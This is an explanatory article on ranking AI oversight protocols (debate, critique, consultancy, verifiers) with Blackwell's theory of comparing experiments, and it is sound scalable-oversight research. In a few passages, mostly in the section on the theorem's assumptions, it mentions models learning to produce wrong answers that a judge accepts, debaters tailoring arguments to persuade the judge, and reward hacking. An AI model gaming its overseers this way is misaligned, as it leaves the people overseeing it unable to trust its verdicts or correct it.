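# Ranking AI oversight protocols by how informative they are: Blackwell's comparison of experiments

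## What is an oversight protocol, and in what sense is it an experiment?

An oversight protocol is a procedure a judge uses to reach a verdict on an AI model's output. The judge may be a person or another model, and is often less capable than the model under review. Protocols differ mainly in what the judge sees, which might be two rival answers, one answer with an argument for it, or the result of an automatic test.

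In statistics, an experiment is any source of evidence about an unknown fact. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as useful as another for every decision someone might base on the evidence. An oversight protocol is also a source of evidence, usually about whether an answer is correct, so Blackwell's theory might be able to rank protocols.

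### Why the judge is often the weaker party

Programmers already approve code that they only partly follow. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In the same survey 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. (A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey.)

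More effort from the reviewer does not always help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that people can often recognise a good result they could not produce, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but that some answers contain flaws too subtle for them to find even with an explanation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that supervision gets harder as the gap between overseer and system widens, and so relies on AI to help with oversight.

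A laboratory training its best model has no stronger model to judge it, and a copy of the same model may share its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation by having a small, fixed model judge a larger one that soon became better than it at the task.

The programmer can use the verdict to decide whether to merge the code or send it back, and developers can use verdicts to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Casper and colleagues outline it, developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those judgements, and then adjust the first model (the policy) so that its outputs score well with the reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the judgements. For instance, Kenton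 and colleagues had their judge model assess each solution to a mathematics problem eight times, and a solution that won six of the eight votes earned a reward of 0.75.

A mistaken decision lets one bad function through, but a mistaken reward can do more damage because the policy learns to produce more of whatever earned it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish these two uses in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. In deployment, the overseer wants to catch a false output, while in training the aim is to make honesty the model's best strategy.

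### Five ways to check one function

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that takes a list of calendar bookings and merges the ones that overlap. The model returns a dozen lines of Python that work when the bookings are sorted by start time. But if a 1 pm booking comes before a 9 am one, the 9 am booking disappears. The user never said the list would be sorted, so the code is wrong, even though it looks fine.

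In a **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees two versions of the function and picks the better one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes this as the basic measurement in RLHF, where developers train the reward model so that differences between its scores predict people's choices. If both versions lose the 9 am booking, the judge still has to pick one, and may well choose the one with tidier comments.

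In **consultancy**, one model argues for an answer (here, that the function is correct) and the judge may ask it questions. The judge might ask about an empty list, get a true and reassuring reply, and never think to ask about order. In the standard form, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In "open" consultancy, the consultant chooses its side, so a capable and mostly honest model will mostly argue for the truth. The paper also includes a baseline in which the judge answers the question without help.

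**Critique.** A second model comments on the function, and the judge reads the code and the comments together. A good critic would point to the vanishing 9 am booking, which the judge could confirm by tracing a few lines. A bad critic might complain about variable names or invent a fault. Critique overlaps with what some papers call debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) both use "debate" for set-ups in which one model answers and another assesses the answer. "Critique" is the plainer word when the first model never gets to reply.

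In **debate**, two models argue against each other before the judge. In the original, zero-sum version by Irving and colleagues, both models see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In the booking function example, one debater might point out the lost booking, and the other might reply that bookings always arrive in order. The first might then quote the user's request, which contains no such promise, so the judge only has to check one sentence. The hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim, and also give mathematical results about ideal debaters. Details vary between experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had both debaters speak at the same time, for three turns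 each of at most 100 words.

**Verifiers.** A verifier checks the answer directly, without a debate. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, a program that compares a final answer with a reference, or a model trained for the purpose. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes two kinds of tests used in a benchmark of repairs to open-source software. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others already pass and should keep passing. A repair counts as correct only if it passes them all. A test suite for the booking function would miss the bug if all its lists happened to be in order. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write them to validate one particular change, so they can fail a different but valid solution.

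### From procedure to table

To treat any of these as an experiment in the statistical sense takes three ingredients. The *state* is the unknown fact, here whether the function is correct or wrong. The *signal* is what somebody observes. The experiment itself is a table giving the probability of each signal in each state. Here is such a table for critique, with invented numbers, supposing that the judge cannot run the code:

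| State | Critic names a failing input | Critic complains vaguely | Critic has no objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function is correct | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Function is wrong | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Each row adds up to 100%. A named input is strong evidence of a bug, because it is six times as likely when the function is wrong as when it is right. A vague complaint is equally likely in both cases, so it is not evidence for or against a bug.

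The table leaves out how many functions are wrong to begin with and how much harm a shipped bug would do. Both depend on who is using the evidence and for what, and leaving them out lets us compare two protocols without first settling either question. The percentages would change with a better critic or harder functions, so the table describes critique by a particular model on a particular range of tasks, not critique in general.

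Two tables can be compared only if they cover the same states. This is a problem for pairwise comparison, which has four possible states (both functions are correct, only the left one is, only the right one is, or neither is), because a preference for the left function doesn't show whether it works. The problem disappears when exactly one of the two is correct, which is how many debate experiments set up their questions.

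A real transcript also contains much more than three columns can represent. It includes the code, the full wording of the critique and whatever else appears on the judge's screen, so a complete table would need a column for every possible text. We can call the experiment described by this complete table, whose signal is everything shown to the judge, the *transcript experiment*. A reader with unlimited time could work out from the code alone whether the function is correct, but real judges cannot, which is why the protocol includes a critic.

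In the *verdict experiment*, the signal is only the judge's final verdict. Given the table above, three judges who see the same transcripts can have very different acceptance rates. A strict judge, who accepts only when the critic has no objection, will accept 70% of correct functions and 20% of wrong ones. A lenient judge, who rejects only when the critic names a failing input, will accept 90% of correct functions and 40% of wrong ones. A judge who ignores the critique and accepts 90% of functions regardless of whether they are correct gives a verdict that carries no information about correctness.

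If the judge relies only on the transcript, the verdict can lose information from it but cannot add any (in Blackwell's terms, the verdict is a "garbling" of the transcript). How much is lost depends on the judge and can vary a great deal. Carro and colleagues used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, for all their debaters and put the debates before different judges. Without any prompting about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance (p = .068). Neither judge's result alone can show whether the debates were uninformative or the judge read them badly. Most arguments about protocol design concern transcripts, but nearly all measurements are of verdicts.

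### Two ways to be wrong

When the verdict is either "accept" or "reject", two numbers completely describe the verdict experiment. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct answers the protocol accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The strict judge above has rates of 70% and 20%, and the lenient one has rates of 90% and 40%.

Most people would reach for accuracy instead, the share of verdicts that are right. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, then

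accuracy = (1 − *w*) × true acceptance rate + *w* × (1 − false acceptance rate).

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each review the same 100 functions, half of which are wrong. The strict judge rejects 15 correct functions and accepts 10 wrong ones. The lenient judge rejects 5 correct functions and accepts 20 wrong ones. Both make 25 mistakes, so both are 75% accurate, but the lenient judge accepts twice as many wrong functions. Accuracy also depends on the share of functions that are wrong, even if each judge's error rates stay the same. The lenient judge is more accurate when one function in ten is wrong (87% to 71%), and the strict judge is more accurate when nine in ten are wrong (79% to 63%).

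This happens with real judges. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models check machine-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would be about 91% accurate, while one that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected far more of the invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy on this mix would be about 82%, so a ranking by accuracy would put it below a judge that accepts everything.

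Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate how a protocol can score well on accuracy without providing any oversight. In their deliberately silly example, OpenTrust, the judge believes whatever the model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would have very high accuracy on them.

The raw share of answers that a judge accepts is no safer a guide to how good the answers are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The share this judge accepts overstates a model's accuracy if the model is right less than 75% of the time and understates it if the model is right more often.

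Other percentages are also easy to mistake for acceptance rates. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed code changes by AI agents from 2024 and 2025. About half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests were not fit to merge, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. The tests are therefore a poor stand-in for maintainers, but this figure is a share of the *accepted* changes, whereas the false acceptance rate is a share of the *bad* ones. Calculating that rate would also require counting the bad changes that the tests stopped. Thele rate also depends on how the state is defined, because maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, so a change could be "correct" but not "mergeable".

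Which error is worse depends on what the verdict is for. A hospital that schedules operating theatres with the booking function should want the strict judge, while someone building a prototype may prefer the lenient one. In training, Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance more harmful because it rewards the policy for flawed reasoning, whereas false rejection only withholds reward from good answers. Both they and Kenton and colleagues (2026) use scores that account for both errors instead of plain accuracy. These scores are better summaries, but any single score still fixes the relative weight of the two errors, and a user who would weigh them differently may disagree with the resulting order.

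No published work appears to have ranked these protocols without choosing such a rate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have a similar aim, but they too use a single score, which measures how much better a model does with the judge by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. The closest work in method is *Multi-agent decision making* by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), which applies Blackwell's framework to combining several models' answers. It remains open whether one oversight protocol can be better than another whatever decision depends on the verdict and however bad each kind of error is.

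## What does Blackwell's theorem say?

Suppose that three protocols each end in a verdict of "accept" or "reject", with these invented acceptance rates:

| Protocol | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 5% |

A is clearly better than B, because it accepts more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. A and C are harder to compare, since A accepts more of both. B also accepts more of both than C does, but no user is better off with B than with C. Blackwell's theorem explains why B and C have a definite order while A and C do not.

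### Three equivalent conditions

Let P and Q be two experiments about the same states, each with a finite number of signals. According to the theorem, if any one of these conditions holds, so do the other two:

1. **Garbling.** Someone who sees P's signal, but not the state, can use random noise to generate a signal that has the same probabilities as Q's in every state.
2. **Utility.** In every decision problem, a user who sees P's signal can expect to do at least as well as one who sees Q's. A decision problem consists of a list of actions, a utility for each action in each state, and a prior (the probabilities that the user gives the states before seeing any evidence).
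3. **Behaviour.** Whatever a user can do with Q, state by state, a user can also do with P. "Merge 70% of correct functions and 40% of wrong ones" is an example of such a behaviour.

P dominates Q when these conditions hold. This three-way statement follows *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021). An overseer cares about utility, but comparing P and Q by utility means checking infinitely many decision problems, whereas the garbling condition involves only the two tables.

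We can reproduce B by flipping A's verdict at random a quarter of the time. A correct answer then passes if A accepts it and the verdict stands, or if A rejects it and the verdict flips, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A wrong answer passes with probability 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.4. These are B's rates, so A dominates B.

C also dominates B, though the noise is more lopsided. If a user of C keeps about 92% of its acceptances and turns about 37% of its rejections into acceptances, the result has exactly B's rates. B accepts more correct answers than C does, but a user of C could match that by accepting some of C's rejections at random.

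Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, credits Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman with the idea of comparing experiments across all decisions. He showed that garbling implies the utility condition and proved the converse when there are only two states, but did not know whether the converse held in general. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction. Some authors therefore call the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem.

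### Finding the garbling, or showing that there is none

For two verdict experiments, the search for a garbling comes down to two equations. To imitate C using A, let *x* be the probability of accepting an answer that A accepts, and *y* the probability of accepting one that A rejects. Matching C's two rates requires

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0.6

0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.05

The only solution is *x* ≈ 0.69 and *y* = −0.225. Since a probability can't be negative, C is not a garbling of A. The practical obstacle is A's high false acceptance rate. To cut it from 30% to 5% by discarding acceptances at random, a user would have to discard five in every six, and would then accept only 15% of the correct answers.

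Imitating A using C would require *x* ≈ 1.34 and *y* ≈ 0.25, which is also impossible because a probability can't be more than 1. Neither protocol dominates the other, so they are *incomparable*.

With more signals there are more unknowns, but the problem has the same form. In the notation of Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, each experiment is a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each signal, and the task is to find a matrix *M* with

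*PM* = *Q*,

where the entries of *M* are non-negative and each of its rows adds up to 1. Row *j* of *M* gives the probabilities of the imitation signals after P's signal *j*. The rows of *M* do not depend on the state, because the person adding the noise cannot see it. All these requirements are linear, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, gives a version that looks for the *M* with the smallest mismatch. When no exact garbling exists, this version also measures how far off the closest imitation is (Le Cam's "deficiency").

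QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with code, compares two experiments in a small example. The first has three signals, with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10% in one state and 10%, 30% and 60% in the other. The second has two signals, with probabilities 75% and 25% in one state and the reverse in the other. The three-signal experiment dominates because a user can reproduce the two-signal one by keeping the two outer signals and tossing a coin to replace the middle signal with one of them. A search for a way to reproduce the three-signal experiment from the two-signal one finds no exact match.

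Similarly, the strict and lenient judges in the previous section each merge the critique table's three columns into two, so each judge's verdict is a garbling of the full table. But the two verdicts are incomparable, because imitating the lenient judge from the strict judge's verdicts would require a probability of 1.2, and the reverse would require a probability of −0.2.

Nobody could run this program on a complete transcript experiment, because the table would be far too large. To show that one kind of transcript dominates another, we would have to find the garbling by thinking about how the protocols work.

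### Why the conditions are equivalent

It is easy to show that garbling implies the other two conditions. Suppose Q is a garbling of P, and take any rule for acting on Q's signal, such as "merge the function if the verdict is accept". A user of P can generate an imitation of Q's signal from P's signal and apply the same rule to it. In every state, the imitation has the same probabilities as the real signal, so each action is just as likely as it would be with Q. The user of P can therefore match any behaviour that is possible with Q and get the same expected utility, whatever the utilities and the prior. Other rules available with P may do better.

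The converse, from behaviour to garbling, has an equally short proof. A user of Q can repeat Q's signal. If a user of P can match that behaviour, the rule for doing so is a garbling that turns P into Q.

The hard part is to show that the utility condition implies garbling. The usual approach is to suppose that Q is not a garbling of P and construct a decision problem in which Q is better than P.

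The experiments that we can make by garbling P form a convex set, because choosing at random between two garblings is another garbling. The set is also closed and bounded, and Q lies outside it, so by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat surface separates Q from the set. Algebraically, this means we can choose a weight for each pair of a state and a Q-signal so that the weighted sum of Q's probabilities is greater than the same weighted sum for any garbling of P.

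Now use the weights as payoffs. Give the user one action for each of Q's signals, make the states equally likely, and let the payoff for an action in a state be the corresponding weight. A user of Q who always takes the action that matches the signal earns Q's weighted sum, divided by the number of states. A user of P needs some rule for turning P's signals into actions. But any such rule is a garbling of P, so this user earns strictly less. Therefore P is not at least as good as Q in every decision problem, which is what we needed to show. (Börgers reaches the same result through a zero-sum game in which one player chooses a decision rule and the other chooses the garbling.)

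For A and C, the separating surface is a line. We can score each behaviour by its true acceptance rate minus twice its false acceptance rate. Following C's verdict scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Following A's verdict scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, while always rejecting scores 0, always accepting scores −1, and doing the opposite of A's verdict scores −1.3. Mixing these rules can't beat the best of them, so the highest possible score with A is 0.3. This score corresponds to a user for whom half the answers are wrong and accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, so that user should choose C.

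### Which users should prefer C?

More generally, suppose half the answers are wrong, and a user gains 1 from accepting a correct answer, loses *k* from accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 from rejecting. The expected utility of following each verdict is

A: 0.45 − 0.15*k*

C: 0.30 − 0.025*k*

These are equal when *k* = 1.2. Below that, A is at least as good, and above it C is. The user can also ignore the verdict, and it is better to accept everything if mistakes do little enough harm, or reject everything if they do enough harm. The table gives the expected utility of the best rule in each case, with an asterisk where the best rule ignores the verdict.

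| Loss from accepting a wrong answer (*k*) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.405 | 0.350* | 0.350* |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.275 |
| 1.2 | 0.270 | 0.110 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0* | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0* | 0* | 0.175 |

B is never better than A or C, as the theorem requires. At *k* = 5, A is useless, because a quarter of the answers it accepts are wrong and the user would rather reject them all. C stays useful until *k* reaches 12.

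The crossover point depends on the share of wrong answers. If only one answer in ten is wrong, A remains at least as good until *k* = 10.8, because the user has fewer chances to make the serious mistake. The prior and the stakes matter only in combination, so someone who rarely sees wrong answers but suffers badly from them can have the same preference as someone who sees many and suffers little from each.

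A single score doesn't show any of this. With half the answers wrong, A is 80% accurate and C is 77.5% accurate. A also has more mutual information with the state (about 0.30 bits, against 0.28 for C), which measures how much the verdict reduces uncertainty on average. Someone going by either number would choose A, which is a mistake whenever *k* is between 1.2 and 12. QuantEcon's lecture notes that, in general, dominance implies higher mutual information but not the other way round.

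Even a large family of scores can mislead in this way. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) gives an example with two pairs of probability distributions. The first pair is at least as far apart as the second by every Rényi divergence of order above 1, an infinite family of distance measures. But the first pair is closer together by total variation distance, which determines how well an ideal user can guess between two equally likely states, so neither pair dominates the other.

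### Dominance in terms of beliefs

A Bayesian user turns each signal into a *posterior*, the probability of each state given that signal. For A, B and C, again with half the answers wrong, the posterior probabilities that the answer is correct are:

| Protocol | After "accept" | After "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 12.5% |
| B | 64% | 33% |
| C | 92% | 30% |

Each protocol's posteriors, weighted by how often each verdict occurs, average to the prior of 50%. So a good experiment can move the user's beliefs further from 50%, but it can't make the user more optimistic on average.

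Blackwell (1951) showed that, with two states and two signals, one experiment dominates another exactly when its range of posteriors contains the other's. B's range, from 33% to 64%, lies inside both A's and C's, so both dominate B. A's range extends lower than C's, and C's extends higher, so A and C are incomparable. An "accept" from C is more trustworthy than one from A, but a "reject" from A is stronger evidence that something is wrong than one from C.

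When there are more than two signals, comparing the ranges of posteriors is not enough to show that one experiment dominates another. An experiment that reveals the truth one time in a hundred, and otherwise gives no information, has posteriors of 0%, 50% and 100%. Its range contains A's, but it does not dominate A because it is nearly always useless.

The version that works for any finite number of signals and states uses *mean-preserving spreads*. P dominates Q exactly when we can get the distribution of P's posteriors by starting with Q's and adding noise that averages to zero at each one. Suppose B actually works by flipping A's verdicts, and B has accepted an answer. The user's belief is 64%. If the user could now see A's original verdict, the belief would rise to 75% (with probability 82%) or fall to 12.5% (with probability 18%). These average to 64%, so the extra information spreads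 the belief out without changing its average.

Spreading beliefs out helps users because they can choose a different action for each belief. For any fixed action, expected utility is a straight-line function of belief. If a user picks the best action at each belief, their expected utility is the highest of several straight lines, which is a convex function. Replacing one belief with several that have the same average never lowers the average of a convex function, so it never lowers the user's expected utility.

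With two states, we can settle dominance by checking only users who accept an answer when their belief that it is correct passes some threshold. In the example above, the threshold is *k*/(1 + *k*), so it is enough to check the accept-or-reject decision at every value of *k*. Decisions with more actions don't need a separate check, because their payoffs amount to combinations of these simple ones.

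### Dominance in ROC curves

The ROC curve shows the highest true acceptance rate (vertical axis) that a user can reach at each false acceptance rate (horizontal axis). For a verdict experiment, it consists of two straight lines, one from (0, 0) to the protocol's own point and one from there to (1, 1). The user rejects everything at (0, 0), follows the verdict at the protocol's point, and accepts everything at (1, 1). The user can reach the other points on each line by choosing at random between the strategies at its two ends.

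With two states, P dominates Q exactly when P's curve is nowhere below Q's. Goela and Raginsky (2018), in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*, state this as the condition that the region enclosed by P's curve contains the region enclosed by Q's. Su applies the same criterion to privacy, where the "user" is an attacker trying to tell which of two datasets produced a published result.

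The curves show why C dominates B. At B's false acceptance rate of 40%, a user of C can reach a true acceptance rate of about 75%, compared with B's 70%. A user of A can reach 91%. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, however, C reaches 60% and A reaches 15%. At 30%, A reaches 90% and C about 71%. The curves for A and C cross at a false acceptance rate of about 22%, and when two curves cross, neither experiment dominates the other.

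If a judge gives a confidence score instead of only a verdict, the curve can have more corners. Reducing the score to "accept" or "reject" keeps only one corner, so a protocol can look incomparable with another that it would dominate if the judge reported the full score.

### What changes with more than two states

ROC curves work only for two states, and a pairwise comparison can have four. The three conditions remain equivalent for any number of states, but dominance becomes much rarer with more states.

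Blackwell's 1951 paper ends with an example of this, which we can adapt to a judge comparing two functions. Suppose there are three states: only the left function is correct, only the right one is, or there is a tie. A sharp judge picks the correct function when there is exactly one and tosses a coin in a tie, so it picks the left function with probability 100%, 0% or 50% in the three states. A dull judge picks it with probability 52%, 49% or 50%, which is almost pure noise.

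Surprisingly, the sharp judge does not dominate the dull one. However the sharp judge's choice is garbled, the probability of each result in a tie is exactly halfway between its probabilities in the other two states. The dull judge's choice is not such a garbling, because its 50% in a tie is not halfway between 52% and 49%. The difference could matter to someone betting on whether there is a tie, when ties make up half of all cases and the other two states a quarter each. The sharp judge's choice leaves the probability of a tie at exactly 50%, while the dull judge's choice moves it to about 49.75% or 50.25%, which gives the bettor a tiny advantage.

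The sharp judge is far better for almost any practical purpose. A failure of dominance means only that the other judge is better for at least one decision, and that decision may be one nobody faces, or the gain may be trivial. Dominance is a very strong result when it does hold, because the dominant judge is then at least as good for every decision.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem relies on five assumptions, all of which are open to doubt for oversight protocols.

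**The user knows the probabilities.** In practice, acceptance rates are estimates from a limited set of questions. Anyone combining two protocols also needs to know how their errors overlap, which is even harder to estimate. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin study a cautious user who knows each source's table but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best worst-case guarantee. With two states and two actions, this user can do no better than to rely on only the best source. Such a user with verdicts from both A and C would use only A if *k* were below 1.2 and only C if it were above.

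**The user is an ideal Bayesian**, who updates beliefs correctly and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. In a verdict experiment, this assumption applies to whoever acts on the verdict, because the judge's mistakes are already part of the table. In a transcript experiment, it applies to the judge. Real judges are not ideal Bayesians, so one transcript can dominate another and still lead a real judge to worse verdicts.

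**The theorem assumes that the signals do not change in response to how people use them.** A thermometer gives the same readings whatever we plan to do with them. But a debater may argue differently after learning what persuades the judge, and a model in training may learn to produce the kinds of wrong answers that a protocol tends to accept. The table of signal probabilities then changes, and a comparison based on the old table may no longer hold.

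**The theorem assumes that processing a signal takes no time or effort.** In the proof, the user of P generates an imitation signal and then applies a rule to it. But a judge with ten minutes may do worse with a 200-page transcript than with a one-page summary, even though the summary is a garbling of the transcript. Van Rooyen (2025) acknowledges that his framework ignores how hard a decision rule may be to carry out. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) considers users who may follow only certain rules, such as those that satisfy a fairness requirement. Noise still can't help these users, as long as any permitted rule remains permitted when they add the garbling step before it. A time limit can break this condition, because the extra step takes time. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work.

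**The theorem assumes one user, who sees one signal and then acts.** Debates run over several turns, and a judge who can ask questions has to make decisions along the way. A panel of judges may divide the evidence between them. *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) extends the theorem to information that arrives over time or is spread among several players, but each case needs its own definition of garbling.

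## What can be said when neither protocol is better for every decision?

Protocol A accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and protocol C accepts 60% and 5%. Neither is better for every decision. The same would be true of one in three pairs drawn at random from all accept-or-reject protocols that accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. A developer choosing between A and C will still want to know how much the choice matters, and to whom.

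### How closely can one protocol imitate another?

Blackwell's garbling condition requires a user of A to imitate C exactly. In the 1960s the statistician Lucien Le Cam asked instead how close the best imitation comes. His measure, *deficiency*, uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For an accept-or-reject verdict, this is just the difference between two acceptance rates. The deficiency of P relative to Q is

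δ(P, Q) = min over garblings *M* of [ max over states *s* of TV(*PM*, *Q* in state *s*) ].

The user picks the noise that makes the imitation's largest error across states as small as possible. A deficiency of zero means P dominates Q.

To imitate C, a user of A should reject whenever A rejects and keep about 54% of A's acceptances. This accepts 48.75% of correct answers and 16.25% of wrong ones. Both rates differ from C's by 11.25 percentage points, so the deficiency is 0.1125. To imitate A, a user of C should keep every acceptance and turn about 41% of the rejections into acceptances. This gives rates of about 76.3% and 43.7%, which both differ from A's by 13.7 points. The table also includes the same calculation for protocol B, which accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones.

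| The user has | Deficiency relative to A | Relative to B | Relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.1125 |
| B | 0.167 | 0 | 0.186 |
| C | 0.137 | 0 | 0 |

According to Le Cam's *randomization theorem*, the deficiency of P relative to Q is also the most payoff a user can lose by having P instead of Q, in any decision whose payoffs all lie between 0 and 1. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, says the result puts "the behavioral loss and the statistical simulation error in the same units".

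For one half of the proof, suppose the imitation is within ε of Q in every state. A user of P can then apply Q's best rule to the imitation, and if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an error of ε in the probabilities changes the expected payoff by at most ε. The other half uses a game in which an opponent chooses the payoffs and the user of P chooses a rule. By the minimax theorem, if the user has some rule that loses at most ε for each choice of payoffs, then there is a single rule that loses at most ε for all of them. When the actions are Q's signals, that rule is the garbling we want. Van Rooyen proves a version that averages the error over a prior instead of using the error in the worst state.

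We can find the decisions where using one protocol instead of the other loses the most. Suppose the payoff is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a mistake. If three answers in four are wrong, the average payoff is 0.8625 with C and 0.75 with A, a difference of 0.1125, and A is no better than rejecting everything. If about 30% of answers are wrong, the average payoff is 0.841 with A and 0.704 with C, a difference of about 0.137, and C is no better than accepting everything.

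A small deficiency is less reassuring when some mistakes are very harmful, because the payoffs have to be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. For example, C's deficiency is only 0.046 relative to a hypothetical protocol that accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones. But if half the answers are wrong, and a user gains 1 from accepting a correct answer and loses 20 from accepting a wrong one, the hypothetical protocol is worth 0.3 to that user and C is worth nothing.

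The developer may also be able to keep both protocols and choose between them once the stakes are clear. Suppose a third protocol tosses a coin to choose between A and C, so it accepts 75% of correct answers and 17.5% of wrong ones. Neither A nor C dominates it, but someone who can choose between A and C for each decision never does worse than with the coin toss. Conversely, Wang proves that if a choice among several experiments is at least as good as another experiment Q for every decision, then some lottery over them dominates Q, provided the user learns which experiment the lottery picked.

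### What if the judge reports a probability?

Some judges report a probability that the answer is correct. A judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares forecasters that may not be calibrated, assuming that users take the forecasts at face value. Its *informativeness gap* is the largest advantage in expected payoff that one forecaster has over another, across all decisions in which the payoff of each action differs by at most 1 between the two states.

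For calibrated forecasters there is a simple formula. Let *F*(*p*) be the share of forecasts that are at most *p*, and let

*S*(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *F*(*p*) d*p*.

This integral is the average amount by which forecasts fall below *t*, counting those above *t* as zero. The advantage of forecaster μ over forecaster ν is then

gap(μ, ν) = 2 × max over *t* of [ *S*_μ(*t*) − *S*_ν(*t*) ].

The formula needs only one threshold because the largest advantage always occurs in a decision with two actions, where the user switches from one to the other at *t*.

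A and C become calibrated forecasters if we replace each verdict with its posterior probability. When half the answers are wrong, A's forecasts are 75% and 12.5%, and C's are 92.3% and 29.6%. At *t* = 0.75, *S* is 0.30625 for C and 0.25 for A, and twice the difference is 0.1125. At *t* = 0.296, *S* is about 0.0685 for A and zero for C, and twice the difference is 0.137. These results match the two deficiencies because, with even priors, the threshold affects the decision in the same way as the share of wrong answers did in the deficiency calculation.

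The match does not hold for other priors. If one answer in ten is wrong, C's largest advantage over A is about 0.029 and A's over C is about 0.073. The informativeness gap is calculated for a given share of wrong answers, while deficiency uses the share that makes the loss largest. A developer who knows roughly how often the model is wrong may therefore find the gap more useful.

Feng and colleagues add a correction to *S*(*t*) for a miscalibrated forecaster. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The corrected quantity simplifies to an average over all forecasts, where each forecast of at most *t* contributes *t* − *y* and each higher forecast contributes zero.

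Feng and colleagues illustrate miscalibration with rain forecasts in a place where it rains half the time. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance, which is calibrated but useless. A second nearly always gives 0% or 100%, and is right when it does, but occasionally gives 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or the reverse. Although miscalibrated, it is at least as good as the first for every decision. A third gives 99% whenever it rains and 1% whenever it doesn't. Feng and colleagues write that the third does worse than the constant forecast in some decisions, but under their own formula the constant forecast has no advantage. Someone who prepares for a 99% chance of rain is at least as well prepared for certain rain as someone who prepares for a 50% chance.

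Another of their examples does show the danger. Suppose a forecaster gives a 51% chance of rain on days when it will stay dry and 49% on days when it will rain. These forecasts barely differ from a constant 50%, but a user who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not will be wrong every day. The constant forecast's advantage is about 0.5. An ideal Bayesian who knew the forecaster's habits would reverse the forecasts and always be right, so in Blackwell's order this forecaster is perfect. The two theories give different results because Blackwell's user knows the table of signal probabilities, while the user here trusts the number. For a judge's confidence scores, the developer has to decide which kind of user is more realistic.

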